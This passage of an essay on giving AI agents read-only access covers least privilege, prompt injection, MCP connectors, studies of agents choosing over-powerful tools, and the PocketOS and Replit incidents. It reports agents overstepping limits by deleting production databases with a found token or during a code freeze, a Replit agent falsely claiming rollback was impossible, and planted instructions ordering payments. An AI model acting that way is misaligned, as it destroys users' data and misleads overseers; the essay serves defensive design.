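# Read-only access for AI systems: how limiting what an AI can change limits the cost of its errors

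## What read-only access is and how it lowers the cost of errors

Read-only access is permission to retrieve information from a computer system but not to change, send, delete or publish anything. Operating systems and databases have long offered it to people and ordinary programs. AI systems now look things up and carry out tasks for their users, so the operators of these systems have to decide whether read-only access is enough, and what they gain or lose by granting nothing more.

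A shop could use an AI assistant for refund requests in two ways. In the first, the assistant reads the customer's message, the order and the refund policy, then drafts a decision for a clerk, who pays or refuses the refund. In the second, the assistant reads the same material and pays the refund itself. Both versions can run on the same model and will then make much the same mistakes, such as misreading a date, confusing two customers with the same name or putting a decimal point in the wrong place. In the first version, a mistake loses the shop money only if the clerk acts on it, while in the second the assistant has already paid the money out.

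Write access is permission to take any action that changes a system or reaches another party. Sending a message counts as writing, even if it changes no record in the sender's own systems, because the sender cannot take back what the recipient has read. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another (an email search, a web browser, a file editor) until it has completed the task.

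A connector is software that gives an AI system access to an outside service such as a database or mailbox. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system with certain permissions. When an assistant that can make payments issues a refund, the model produces only a line of structured text containing a tool's name and an amount. The connector turns that line into a request and attaches the credential, which the payment system checks before it pays. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a valid credential does not establish that a request is legitimate, because legitimacy also depends on whose authority the request uses and for what task. They apply this to low-risk reads as well as writes. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between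 November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions, so assistants that can make payments are getting easier to build.

The blast radius of a system is everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before someone has to authorise more. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) determines an agent's blast radius by what it can reach, not by the size of its usual task. This includes its credentials, file permissions and network routes, and any other service that will act on its behalf. If the shop's credential allows refunds of any amount on any order, the blast radius is the whole account, even on a day when every request is about a $40 pair of shoes.

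### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Read-only access applies a general rule called least privilege: a program or person gets only the permissions that the present job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) named the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for secure systems. Their first reason for it was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Their other reason was that it shortens investigations. If the shop finds an unexplained refund, it has to examine every program that could have paid it, but it can skip the drafting assistant, which can't issue refunds.

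For the drafting assistant, least privilege means read-only access, because a draft needs nothing more. For an assistant that pays refunds, it includes some permission to pay. Permissions are harder to set for agents because the job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and then to summarise the same issue. The first request needs write access to one comment box, while the second needs no write access. The maker of a phone app can settle its permissions before anyone installs it, but the right permissions for an agent change from one request to the next.

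Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, concludes that organisations cannot fit permissions to individual tasks at scale, because they assign work by the hour but revise access rules far more slowly. This may well be right, and it is a fair objection to least privilege as an ideal. It is a weaker objection to a read-only default, because the operator doesn't have to predict what each task will need. The operator withholds all write permissions, and someone has to request each exception. Jarmak recommends this arrangement, in which an agent's ordinary identity can only read and every write needs a separate, time-limited grant for one named action on one target.

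Jarmak also warns against restricting read access too much. One company reported that agents that could see too little made decisions based on incomplete information. An agent investigating a failed software release benefits from seeing the settings, the logs and the version now running, but it doesn't need to be able to change them. Similarly, the drafting assistant should probably see the customer's whole order history, since without it the draft will be worse and the clerk will have to repeat the search.

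Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and list what the system allows, because mistakes in such a list are easier to notice. If someone leaves out a permitted action, the system refuses a legitimate request and a user soon complains, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden ones may go through for years without anyone noticing. Connectors for AI systems often allow whatever hasn't been forbidden. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which examines a widely used standard for connectors, the official connector for the code-hosting site GitHub offers more than 90 tools, some of them high-risk, and most of the programs that run agents give users no easy way to pick a safe subset. Nearly all of those programs also switch on new tools as the connector's maker adds them. An operator who had blocked every dangerous tool by name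 would be exposed again when an update added a new tool for deleting a project.

Besides making its own mistakes, the program can misuse its authority because someone else has steered it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, from a company called Tymshare that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company gave it permission to write in the compiler's own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

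The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to tell the operating system that this request came from the user and should be checked against the user's rights. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. One repair he considers is for the compiler to refuse that file name, but the directory held other sensitive files. His own solution is a token, called a capability, that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so that no program uses one party's permission on another party's file. He also observes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence.

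An agent with write access is in the same position as the compiler, but it can take instructions from anything it reads, whereas the compiler took only a file name from outside. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads, which the AI then treats as instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker controls, and the reply includes an instruction to authorise a $500 payment, which an agent with a payment credential might follow.

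Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has adopted Hardy's term. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the model does not distinguish data from instructions. It receives both as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Its advice, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce both the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

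Read-only access limits the harm an error can do. Without its licence to write there, Tymshare's compiler could not have overwritten the billing file, whatever name the user typed. If a customer tells the shop that a manager has already approved a $900 refund, the drafting assistant may accept the claim and recommend paying it. The clerk then sees the $900 recommendation next to a $40 order and can reject it before any money is paid.

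### Why an instruction is not a permission

The shop might try to get the same protection more easily by giving the assistant the refund credential and instructing it in the prompt never to pay a refund without a clerk's approval. This would work most of the time, but the instruction is only input to the model, and the payment system never receives it. If the model requests a refund without approval, the credential is still valid and the payment goes through. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the point between a model's decision and an event in the world the execution boundary, and holds that enforcement is possible only there. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that a rule trained or prompted into a model holds only with some probability, which shifts with the input, so an attacker can still search for the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable guard gets wrong.

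*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared forbidding tools in a prompt with blocking access to them. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most fitting tool was one the agent had no right to use, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5. With no rule in the prompt, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama, 11.5% for Claude Haiku and 37% for Qwen. Uppala then added a filter that removed the forbidden tools from the list before a model saw it and refused any call to them, and the rate fell to zero for all three.

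One of Uppala's tasks resembles the refund shop example. An analytics agent receives a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, with instructions to override the access controls and process an urgent refund of $5,000. Claude Haiku chose the refund tool. Across the 50 tasks with this kind of claim to special authority, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time when given no rule and 22% of the time when given the full list.

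These percentages probably overstate the problem. The models were small or already dated, the tasks were designed to tempt them, Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, and the set-up forced the models to call a tool even when declining was the sensible response. The zero doesn't depend on the experiment, since a model cannot use a tool that the filter withholds. Newer models also seem to do better. Kanchi tested whether agents keep to their assigned work when the software would let them interfere with another agent's. Results varied a good deal by model, and two recent ones kept to their own work in all 100 episodes. *Subjects, Not Authors* mentions an evaluation in which the ordinary production software and system prompt around a model could cut its measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

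Instructions are useful because they reduce how often the model attempts the forbidden action, and a hundredfold reduction is worth having. But the shop has to measure that frequency again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. A permission determines whether an attempt succeeds, and it applies the same way to every model.

### What a reader's check is worth

Read-only access has a price, because someone has to read the drafts. Whether the price is worth paying depends on a few quantities. For each type of error, let p be the share of cases in which the assistant makes it and c the cost when it takes effect. If the assistant has write access, every error takes effect, and the expected loss per case is the sum over all types of error:

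Σ p·c

With read-only access a person reviews each case at a cost of r and catches a share d of the errors of each type. Only the rest take effect, so the expected loss per case is:

r + Σ p·(1 − d)·c

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves Σ p·d·c − r. Read-only access therefore pays when

Σ p·d·c > r

or in words, when the errors that readers catch would have cost more than the reading does.

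Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests (all figures here are invented). In 2% of cases the assistant makes an ordinary error that costs $50, and in one case it makes a disastrous error that costs $100,000. Review costs $0.50 a case. Careful reviewers catch 70% of ordinary errors and 90% of disastrous ones, while hurried reviewers catch 20% and 30%.

| Expected loss over 10,000 cases | Write access | Read-only, careful readers | Read-only, hurried readers |
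|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $10,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| The rare error | $100,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Review | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $18,000 | $83,000 |

Careful readers prevent $97,000 of expected losses, and $90,000 of that comes from a single case. Without that case, the shop would spend $5,000 on careful review to save $7,000, which is barely worthwhile, and hurried review would cost more than it saved. The benefit is therefore easy to underrate, because a manager who tests the assistant that can make payments on 500 requests has only about a 5% chance of seeing the disastrous error. In the other 95% of trials, the manager sees a handful of $50 mistakes and reasonably questions whether the clerks are needed. Deciding how much evidence would justify write access is harder, since a short trial provides so little information about rare errors.

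The $10,000 in the careful readers' column is an average that no shop would actually record. The clerk catches the disastrous error nine times out of ten, which leaves a total of $8,000 for the batch, and misses it one time in ten, which brings the total to $108,000.

The table also shows that losses depend heavily on the reader. The assistant, its errors and its permissions are identical in the two read-only columns, yet the losses differ by $65,000. At a wage of $30 an hour, $0.50 buys one minute of a clerk's attention, and about 49 drafts in 50 have nothing wrong for the clerk to find. Jarmak notes that reviewers who see a stream of nearly identical requests learn to approve them by reflex, so d is likely to fall as the volume grows. Experiments with doctors give some idea of d in practice. The shop could pay for slower reading. In this example, at the careful readers' catch rates, review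 is worth buying at up to $9.70 a case.

An alternative to read-only access is to lower c directly. Suppose the $100,000 loss is a $1,000 refund with the decimal point two places off. If the payment system refused any refund above $500 from the assistant, the disastrous error would cost at most $500, and write access would lose $10,500 over the whole batch. Under the same ceiling, read-only access would lose $8,050 with careful readers and $13,350 with hurried ones, so a shop with hurried clerks would do better to keep the ceiling and let the assistant pay. But a ceiling only stops the disaster its designer thought of. An assistant stuck in a loop can still lose $100,000 by paying $500 two hundred times, unless the payment system also limits the daily total.

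The model leaves out several drawbacks of read-only access: customers wait longer when a clerk has to read each draft, clerks still have to correct the errors they catch, and they will sometimes reject correct drafts. These drawbacks matter most where errors are cheap and hardly at all where one error can cost $100,000.

### What has to be true for the model to hold

The expression for read-only access leaves out harm that the assistant does directly, which assumes that something other than the model enforces the restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder required a system to check every access to every object. An agent can get around an incomplete check in several ways, such as using a connector that its maker describes as read-only but that holds a credential with wider rights, or asking a second service to make the change. Jarmak's test is to attempt the forbidden write with the agent's ordinary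 identity. The restriction passes only if the system that holds the data refuses the write.

The model also holds only if reading has no effect outside the system. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and a read-only rule restricts only modification. The assistant can still repeat anything it can read, possibly to someone with no right to see it. A read is also a request to another computer, and whoever programmed that computer decides how it responds.

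Finally, the model assumes that the clerks check the drafts. If they approve every draft unread, d is zero for every type of error, and the shop loses $115,000 on the 10,000 requests, $5,000 more than if it had let the assistant pay the refunds itself.

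## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments, vehicles and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, later published its own.

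According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system on which developers test changes before customers get them. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk storage attached to a service. To do this it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway. The agent found one, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains, in a file unrelated to its task. It used that token to send a single command deleting the volume. Within nine seconds, Railway's system had erased the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

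The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

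Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatch, the token's original purpose and the harm to the rental firms. He was angry with both vendors and had already contacted lawyers. Railway had a product to defend, but *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company, confirms the facts that matter most for access control: the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted the volume at once with no way to undo it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

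The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane believed they were deleted along with the volume, and he cites a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or disaster. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used. The difference had no practical effect for Crane over the weekend, because he couldn't restore the data himself and Railway still couldn't tell him 30 hours later whether anyone could restore it.

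### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote several paragraphs blaming itself, which Crane calls a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated all its principles. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security firm Keeper Security, who calls the explanation "revealing".

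The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it did anything. A language model answers a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far, and by then the conversation contained a deleted database and a demand for an explanation. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just watched a chatbot contribute to a major mistake could expect it to assign blame accurately. Someone with the session log could check a few of the claims, such as whether the agent ever opened Railway's documentation, but could not confirm that it "guessed". The rule quoted in the confession also applies only loosely, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API isn't a git command.

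Guccione concludes that this was a failure of access control. That conclusion doesn't depend on the confession, because the token would have worked whatever the reason for the request.

### What read-only credentials would have changed

The agent chose the wrong remedy. If the only credentials it could reach had been read-only, it could have made the same mistake, but PocketOS would have received only a recommendation to delete a volume. A person would have had to delete the volume, and might well have checked its contents first.

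People make this mistake too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer with two volumes attached to the same place deleted one to clear the conflict, then found that it held the production data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes using the same API call that PocketOS's agent used. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and didn't offer to look for an offsite copy. Perhaps the two cases differed technically, or perhaps the publicity around Crane's post helped. Either way, PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back.

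The token also gave far more access than its purpose required. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to pick. Both seem partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens that differ in which resources they reach, but none of the types customers create in the dashboard is read-only. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, but one limited to production, which is presumably where the customers' domains were, probably would not have.

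Crane could not have used a read-only token for the domains either, because adding a domain is a write. He needed permission to change domains and nothing else. The agent could have done its diagnosis with a read-only token, but Railway didn't offer one. In the thread *API Token Read Only Access*, the customer mariocodesforfun asks for one and learns that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. Another customer in the thread wants a read-only token for use with AI agents. The request is not unusual. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists a read-only option, along with permissions for single actions on single types of resource.

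Railway's API also carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. With a read-only token, Railway would have refused the request. For tokens that can write, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and his suggestions include typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. Typing the name is a decent check on a person who clicks too fast but a poor one on an agent, since this agent had already put the volume's identifier into its command and could have added the name as easily. A text message to Crane's phone would have been much better, and so would an email, provided the agent couldn't read his mailbox.

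The last failure was keeping the backups on the same volume as the data they were supposed to protect. With read-only credentials the agent could not have deleted them, but Crane would have kept believing he had usable backups until something else destroyed the volume. Restricting agents is no substitute for storing a copy elsewhere, as antjanlaban's loss shows.

### Credentials in readable files

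By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS meant to let the agent delete production data. But the agent could read files and run commands, and one of the files contained a token that allowed deletion. An agent effectively has write access if it can read a write credential and send it to the system that accepts it.

To work out what an agent can do, an operator has to start with the permissions it was meant to have and add whatever each credential in its readable files permits. Some of those credentials may open other systems with more files and credentials, so the operator has to repeat the search until no new access turns up. This is why Jarmak includes credentials in an agent's blast radius. At PocketOS, the agent got from a staging task to the whole hosting account in a single step.

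An assistant that can read files but can send text only to its user can't use a token it finds, although it can repeat the token to someone who will. Coding agents usually have a terminal, and PocketOS's agent needed only one ordinary command that makes a web request to delete the database. Making every file on the machine read-only would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent didn't have to change a file.

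A commenter on sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, remarks that anyone who doesn't keep a production key in a random file should be fine. That is partly right, but Crane writes that he would never have stored his token if he had known what it could do. Credentials also accumulate on developers' machines over the years, and an agent can search every folder faster than the developer can remember what is in them.

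An agent is safer to run where it can't find other credentials. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account with minimal permissions, which is good advice as long as the agent can't also read the developer's files. Short-lived tokens also help. When a user signs in through the browser to let another application act on Railway, Railway can limit that application to viewing, and each access token expires after an hour. With that expiry, a token left over from last month's domain change would have been useless. But Railway's guidance directs an agent on the user's own machine to its command-line tool, and logging in to it stores a session on the machine.

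### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent of Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the production system. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, and the agent still had write access to the database.

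The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway and recovered the data. LatestLY (2025) reproduces his post saying that Replit was wrong and the rollback worked. This is another reason to distrust what an agent writes about its own accidents. If Lemkin had believed the false statement, it might have harmed him more than the deletion did, purely through text that he read and acted on.

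Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback, and build a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these measures in daily work, because it lets the agent write freely to data that nobody depends on. But at Crane's company, PocketOS, the agent was already working in a separate staging environment when it found a token that also worked on production. Separating the databases therefore protects production only if they have separate credentials and the agent can't read the production ones.

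### Undoing an action instead of forbidding it

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by making deletions easier to reverse, not by making agents read-only. It had introduced a waiting period for deleted projects in *Changelog #0230* (2025) and later extended it to volumes.

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains why the agent's deletion took effect immediately. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, Railway restores the volume; otherwise, it permanently deletes the data. However, the software skipped the wait when a request didn't specify one, and the API call used by PocketOS's agent didn't. Railway has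 since applied the 48-hour wait to API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

This would have helped PocketOS a great deal. Crane noticed the loss quickly enough to alert Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion before the rental firms opened on Saturday. It also lets the agent delete a staging volume nobody needs, which read-only access would prevent. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) argues that owners should be able to hand database management to an agent, and that such disasters are failures of tools more than of agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, but the argument has some force, since an agent with read-only credentials can report on a database and can't manage it. In the refund shop example, an undo would reduce the harm from each error instead of relying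 on a clerk to catch it beforehand.

How far an undo can replace a restriction depends on the action. An action is reversible if someone can undo it completely, at a known cost and within a known time. Deleting a volume on Railway now comes fairly close, but the 48 hours help only if somebody notices the deletion. People notice at once when a booking system stops working on a Friday afternoon. But if an archive that the accountant opens at the end of the month is deleted that same afternoon, it could be gone for good by Sunday unless an administrator reads the email.

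An undo also covers only the operations it was built for. A Railway customer posting as ebuka101 deleted an entire environment, asked for it back about 24 hours later, and learned that the waiting period did not apply to environments. A waiting period on deletions also doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent changes the return date on every booking, the volume stays in place and there is no deletion to cancel. Some systems have no undo at all. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

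The agent must not be able to cut the waiting period short, either. The simplified code that Abdelwahab published accepts a signal that skips the delay and lets the deletion go ahead immediately. This is convenient for an administrator who is sure, but if an agent's credential could send the signal, the owner would have no more protection than Crane had in April.

Waiting 48 hours to delete a volume also causes problems, though smaller ones. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer can't start a replacement service because the deleted volume still counts towards a storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the success message didn't mention the delay, so meirelon kept repeating a deletion that had already succeeded. Most owners of a production database would gladly accept these irritations.

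An undo restores the data, but other people may have relied on it in the meantime. PocketOS had its records back on Monday, but the rental firms had spent Saturday facing customers they couldn't identify. The firms had also kept working from a three-month-old copy, so somebody presumably had to merge the weekend's bookings with the recovered ones.

An undo feature can't take back a message that has been delivered or data that has been disclosed. If the agent had posted the rental customers' records to an outside address, the recipient would still have had the names even if Railway had restored every row of the database. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that the sender can cancel them, but this works only because the messages haven't left the system yet. A held message is effectively a draft, and an assistant can write drafts without having permission to send them.

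## Database connectors for AI agents: where a read-only rule is enforced

PocketOS's agent sent its command straight to Railway with a token it had found. When an operator deliberately connects an agent to a database, the agent usually uses a connector, and each request passes through several programs before it reaches the data. The operator can set a read-only rule at any of them. People call all of these arrangements "read-only", from a sentence in a prompt to a refusal by the database itself, although they differ greatly in strength.

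### One query from the model to the database

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the common standard for connectors. It defines the format of messages between a connector, called a server in MCP, and the program that runs the model, called a client. Cursor is one such client.

Suppose the refund shop connects its drafting assistant to the order database, and a clerk asks how many refunds a customer has had this year. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the client can ask the connector what tools it has. For each tool, the connector returns a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the input the tool accepts. The client gives the model this list and the clerk's question. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and the client sends the call to the connector. The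 message contains very little. An example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the July 2026 version of the standard consists of a tool called "search", the word "otters", the client's name and version, and some technical headers.

The connector logs in to the database with its own account and submits the query. If that account has permission to run the query, the database returns the matching rows through the connector, and the model writes the clerk an answer.

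In this arrangement the database checks only the connector's account. It gets no information about whether the clerk wanted the query, the model misunderstood the clerk, or a customer planted the request in a complaint. According to the software company VMware, MCP doesn't define which queries a connector may accept or how it logs in to the database. So two connectors can both conform to MCP even if one only lets an agent count refunds and the other also lets it delete them.

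| Where the rule sits | What enforces it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model's own compliance | A misjudgement, a planted instruction, or an error the model tries to work around |
| The list of tools shown to the model | The client or connector, which withholds write tools and refuses calls to them | A tool that can both read and write, a new tool that arrives with an update, or a hidden tool that still runs when called by name |
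| The connector's own filter | The connector's code, which inspects or wraps each query | A bug, or a way of writing that its author didn't foresee |
| The database account's permissions | The database, which checks each statement against the account's rights | An account with more rights than the operator realises |
| A separate copy of the data | The absence of any route to the live data | A credential or tool that reaches the live data anyway |

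### Leaving the choice to the model

Uppala's models sometimes chose forbidden tools despite a rule in the prompt. Operators often give an agent several permitted tools and expect it to pick the least powerful one that works.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this. They built 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, the largest of which was databases. Each task came with six tools, three of them more powerful than necessary, and any of the six could complete it. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because using a powerful tool is reasonable when the weaker ones can't do the job. The simulation made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the agent five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a violation whenever the agent used a powerful tool while it still had a weaker one to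 try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. On the database tasks alone, rates ranged from 1.2% for Claude to 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Errors triggered much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but used one in 13 more tasks after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two.

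Ordinary safety training did little to reduce excessive tool use. When Yang and colleagues trained Ministral 8B against harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of excessive tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, excessive tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks were harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

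The model may choose poorly because it lacks clear information about what each tool can do. Since March 2025, MCP has let the maker of a connector attach a label called readOnlyHint to a tool, along with labels for whether the tool can destroy data or reach outside systems. A tool without labels is treated as one that may do all of these things, including write. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses in its post on these labels that they are all hints. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, similarly states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's labels.

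The rule exists because the connector's maker writes the label, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the tool does. A malicious maker can deliberately mark a tool that deletes records as read-only, and an honest maker can do the same by mistake, so even a trusted maker's label may be wrong.

Even an accurate label helps only if the model uses it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use MCP's hints. They ran a related test on the same 544 tasks with eight models. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a note giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. For a task that involved changing an employee's manager, for example, the tools that went through the normal personnel system were rated 3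 or 4, while one that skipped its checks and wrote directly to the employee database was rated 8.

Another condition replaced the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege and, after an error, to retry at the same level first. The remaining conditions used both, neither, or a control note giving only the tool's typical response time. In the main runs, the first call to each weaker tool failed and a second call succeeded, so no agent ever needed a powerful tool. With some side experiments, the study comprised 27,456 runs. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show the pattern well:

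| Share of tasks, Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool before trying every weaker one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response time only | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege notes halved the premature use of powerful tools and the control notes did not, so the model was responding to the content of the notes. Mostly, though, it tried each weaker tool once and then used a powerful one. The instruction worked better, but it also included advice to retry, and retrying solved every task in this set-up. Some of the instruction's advantage may come from that advice, so the advantage may be smaller where retrying doesn't help.

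With notes and instruction together, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool fell from 16% to 2.4%, and Kimi K2.5's share fell from 87.3% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one in any condition, but with neither notes nor instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Parkinson and colleagues count this as an unfinished task but note that it may be the safer outcome.

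These percentages are poor estimates of what happens in real companies. Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, and neither included the strongest current models. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 55.9% in Yang and colleagues' study and 12.9% in the later one, although both used the same tasks and basic prompt. The studies give better evidence that the model, the wording of the prompt and a temporary network error can all change how much power an agent uses.

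Parkinson and colleagues conclude that privilege notes can complement enforcement but can't replace it. This seems right even for GPT-5.2. If the refund shop's tools failed in this way on 1% of its 10,000 requests, GPT-5.2 at its best rate would use a powerful tool two or three times. The shop could tolerate that if the worst result were a $50 mistake, but not if the tool could delete the order table.

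A refused write also reaches the model as an error message. Neither study tested refusals, but an agent that looks for a stronger tool after a failed connection may well do the same after a refusal, so a read-only rule has to cover every tool and credential the agent can reach.

### Withholding the write tools

An operator can prevent an agent from using powerful tools by leaving them off its tool list. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat this list as a security control. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail. If those tools are on the list when the agent reads an attacker's message, the mailbox is safe only if the model refuses to misuse them. Their method adds a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation, has authorised it. Del Rosario,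 Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend a similar approach for agents that plan their steps in advance. Such an agent gets the calculator for the step that adds up a total, and the email tool only for the step that sends it.

Hiding a tool works only if the software that runs the tools also refuses calls to any that aren't on the list, as Iyer and Babu assume it does. Otherwise, an attacker could put the hidden tool's name in a message, and the model could call it. Their protection also fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, for instance because the software accepts a line in an email as proof that the user has confirmed a recipient.

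Even a trusted connector can add tools after the operator has checked the list. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* therefore recommends a policy in the operator's cloud account that blocks all tools with write access from production resources. The policy covers new tools even if the operator doesn't notice them.

A database tool that accepts any SQL query can both read and write. The connector from Supabase, a company that hosts databases, lets an operator enable only some groups of tools, but the database group includes execute_sql, which runs whatever SQL the model writes. If an operator removed every tool with "create" or "delete" in its name, the agent could still empty a table through execute_sql. To make execute_sql read-only, the operator has to restrict the queries it can run, either in the connector or in the database.

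### Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector

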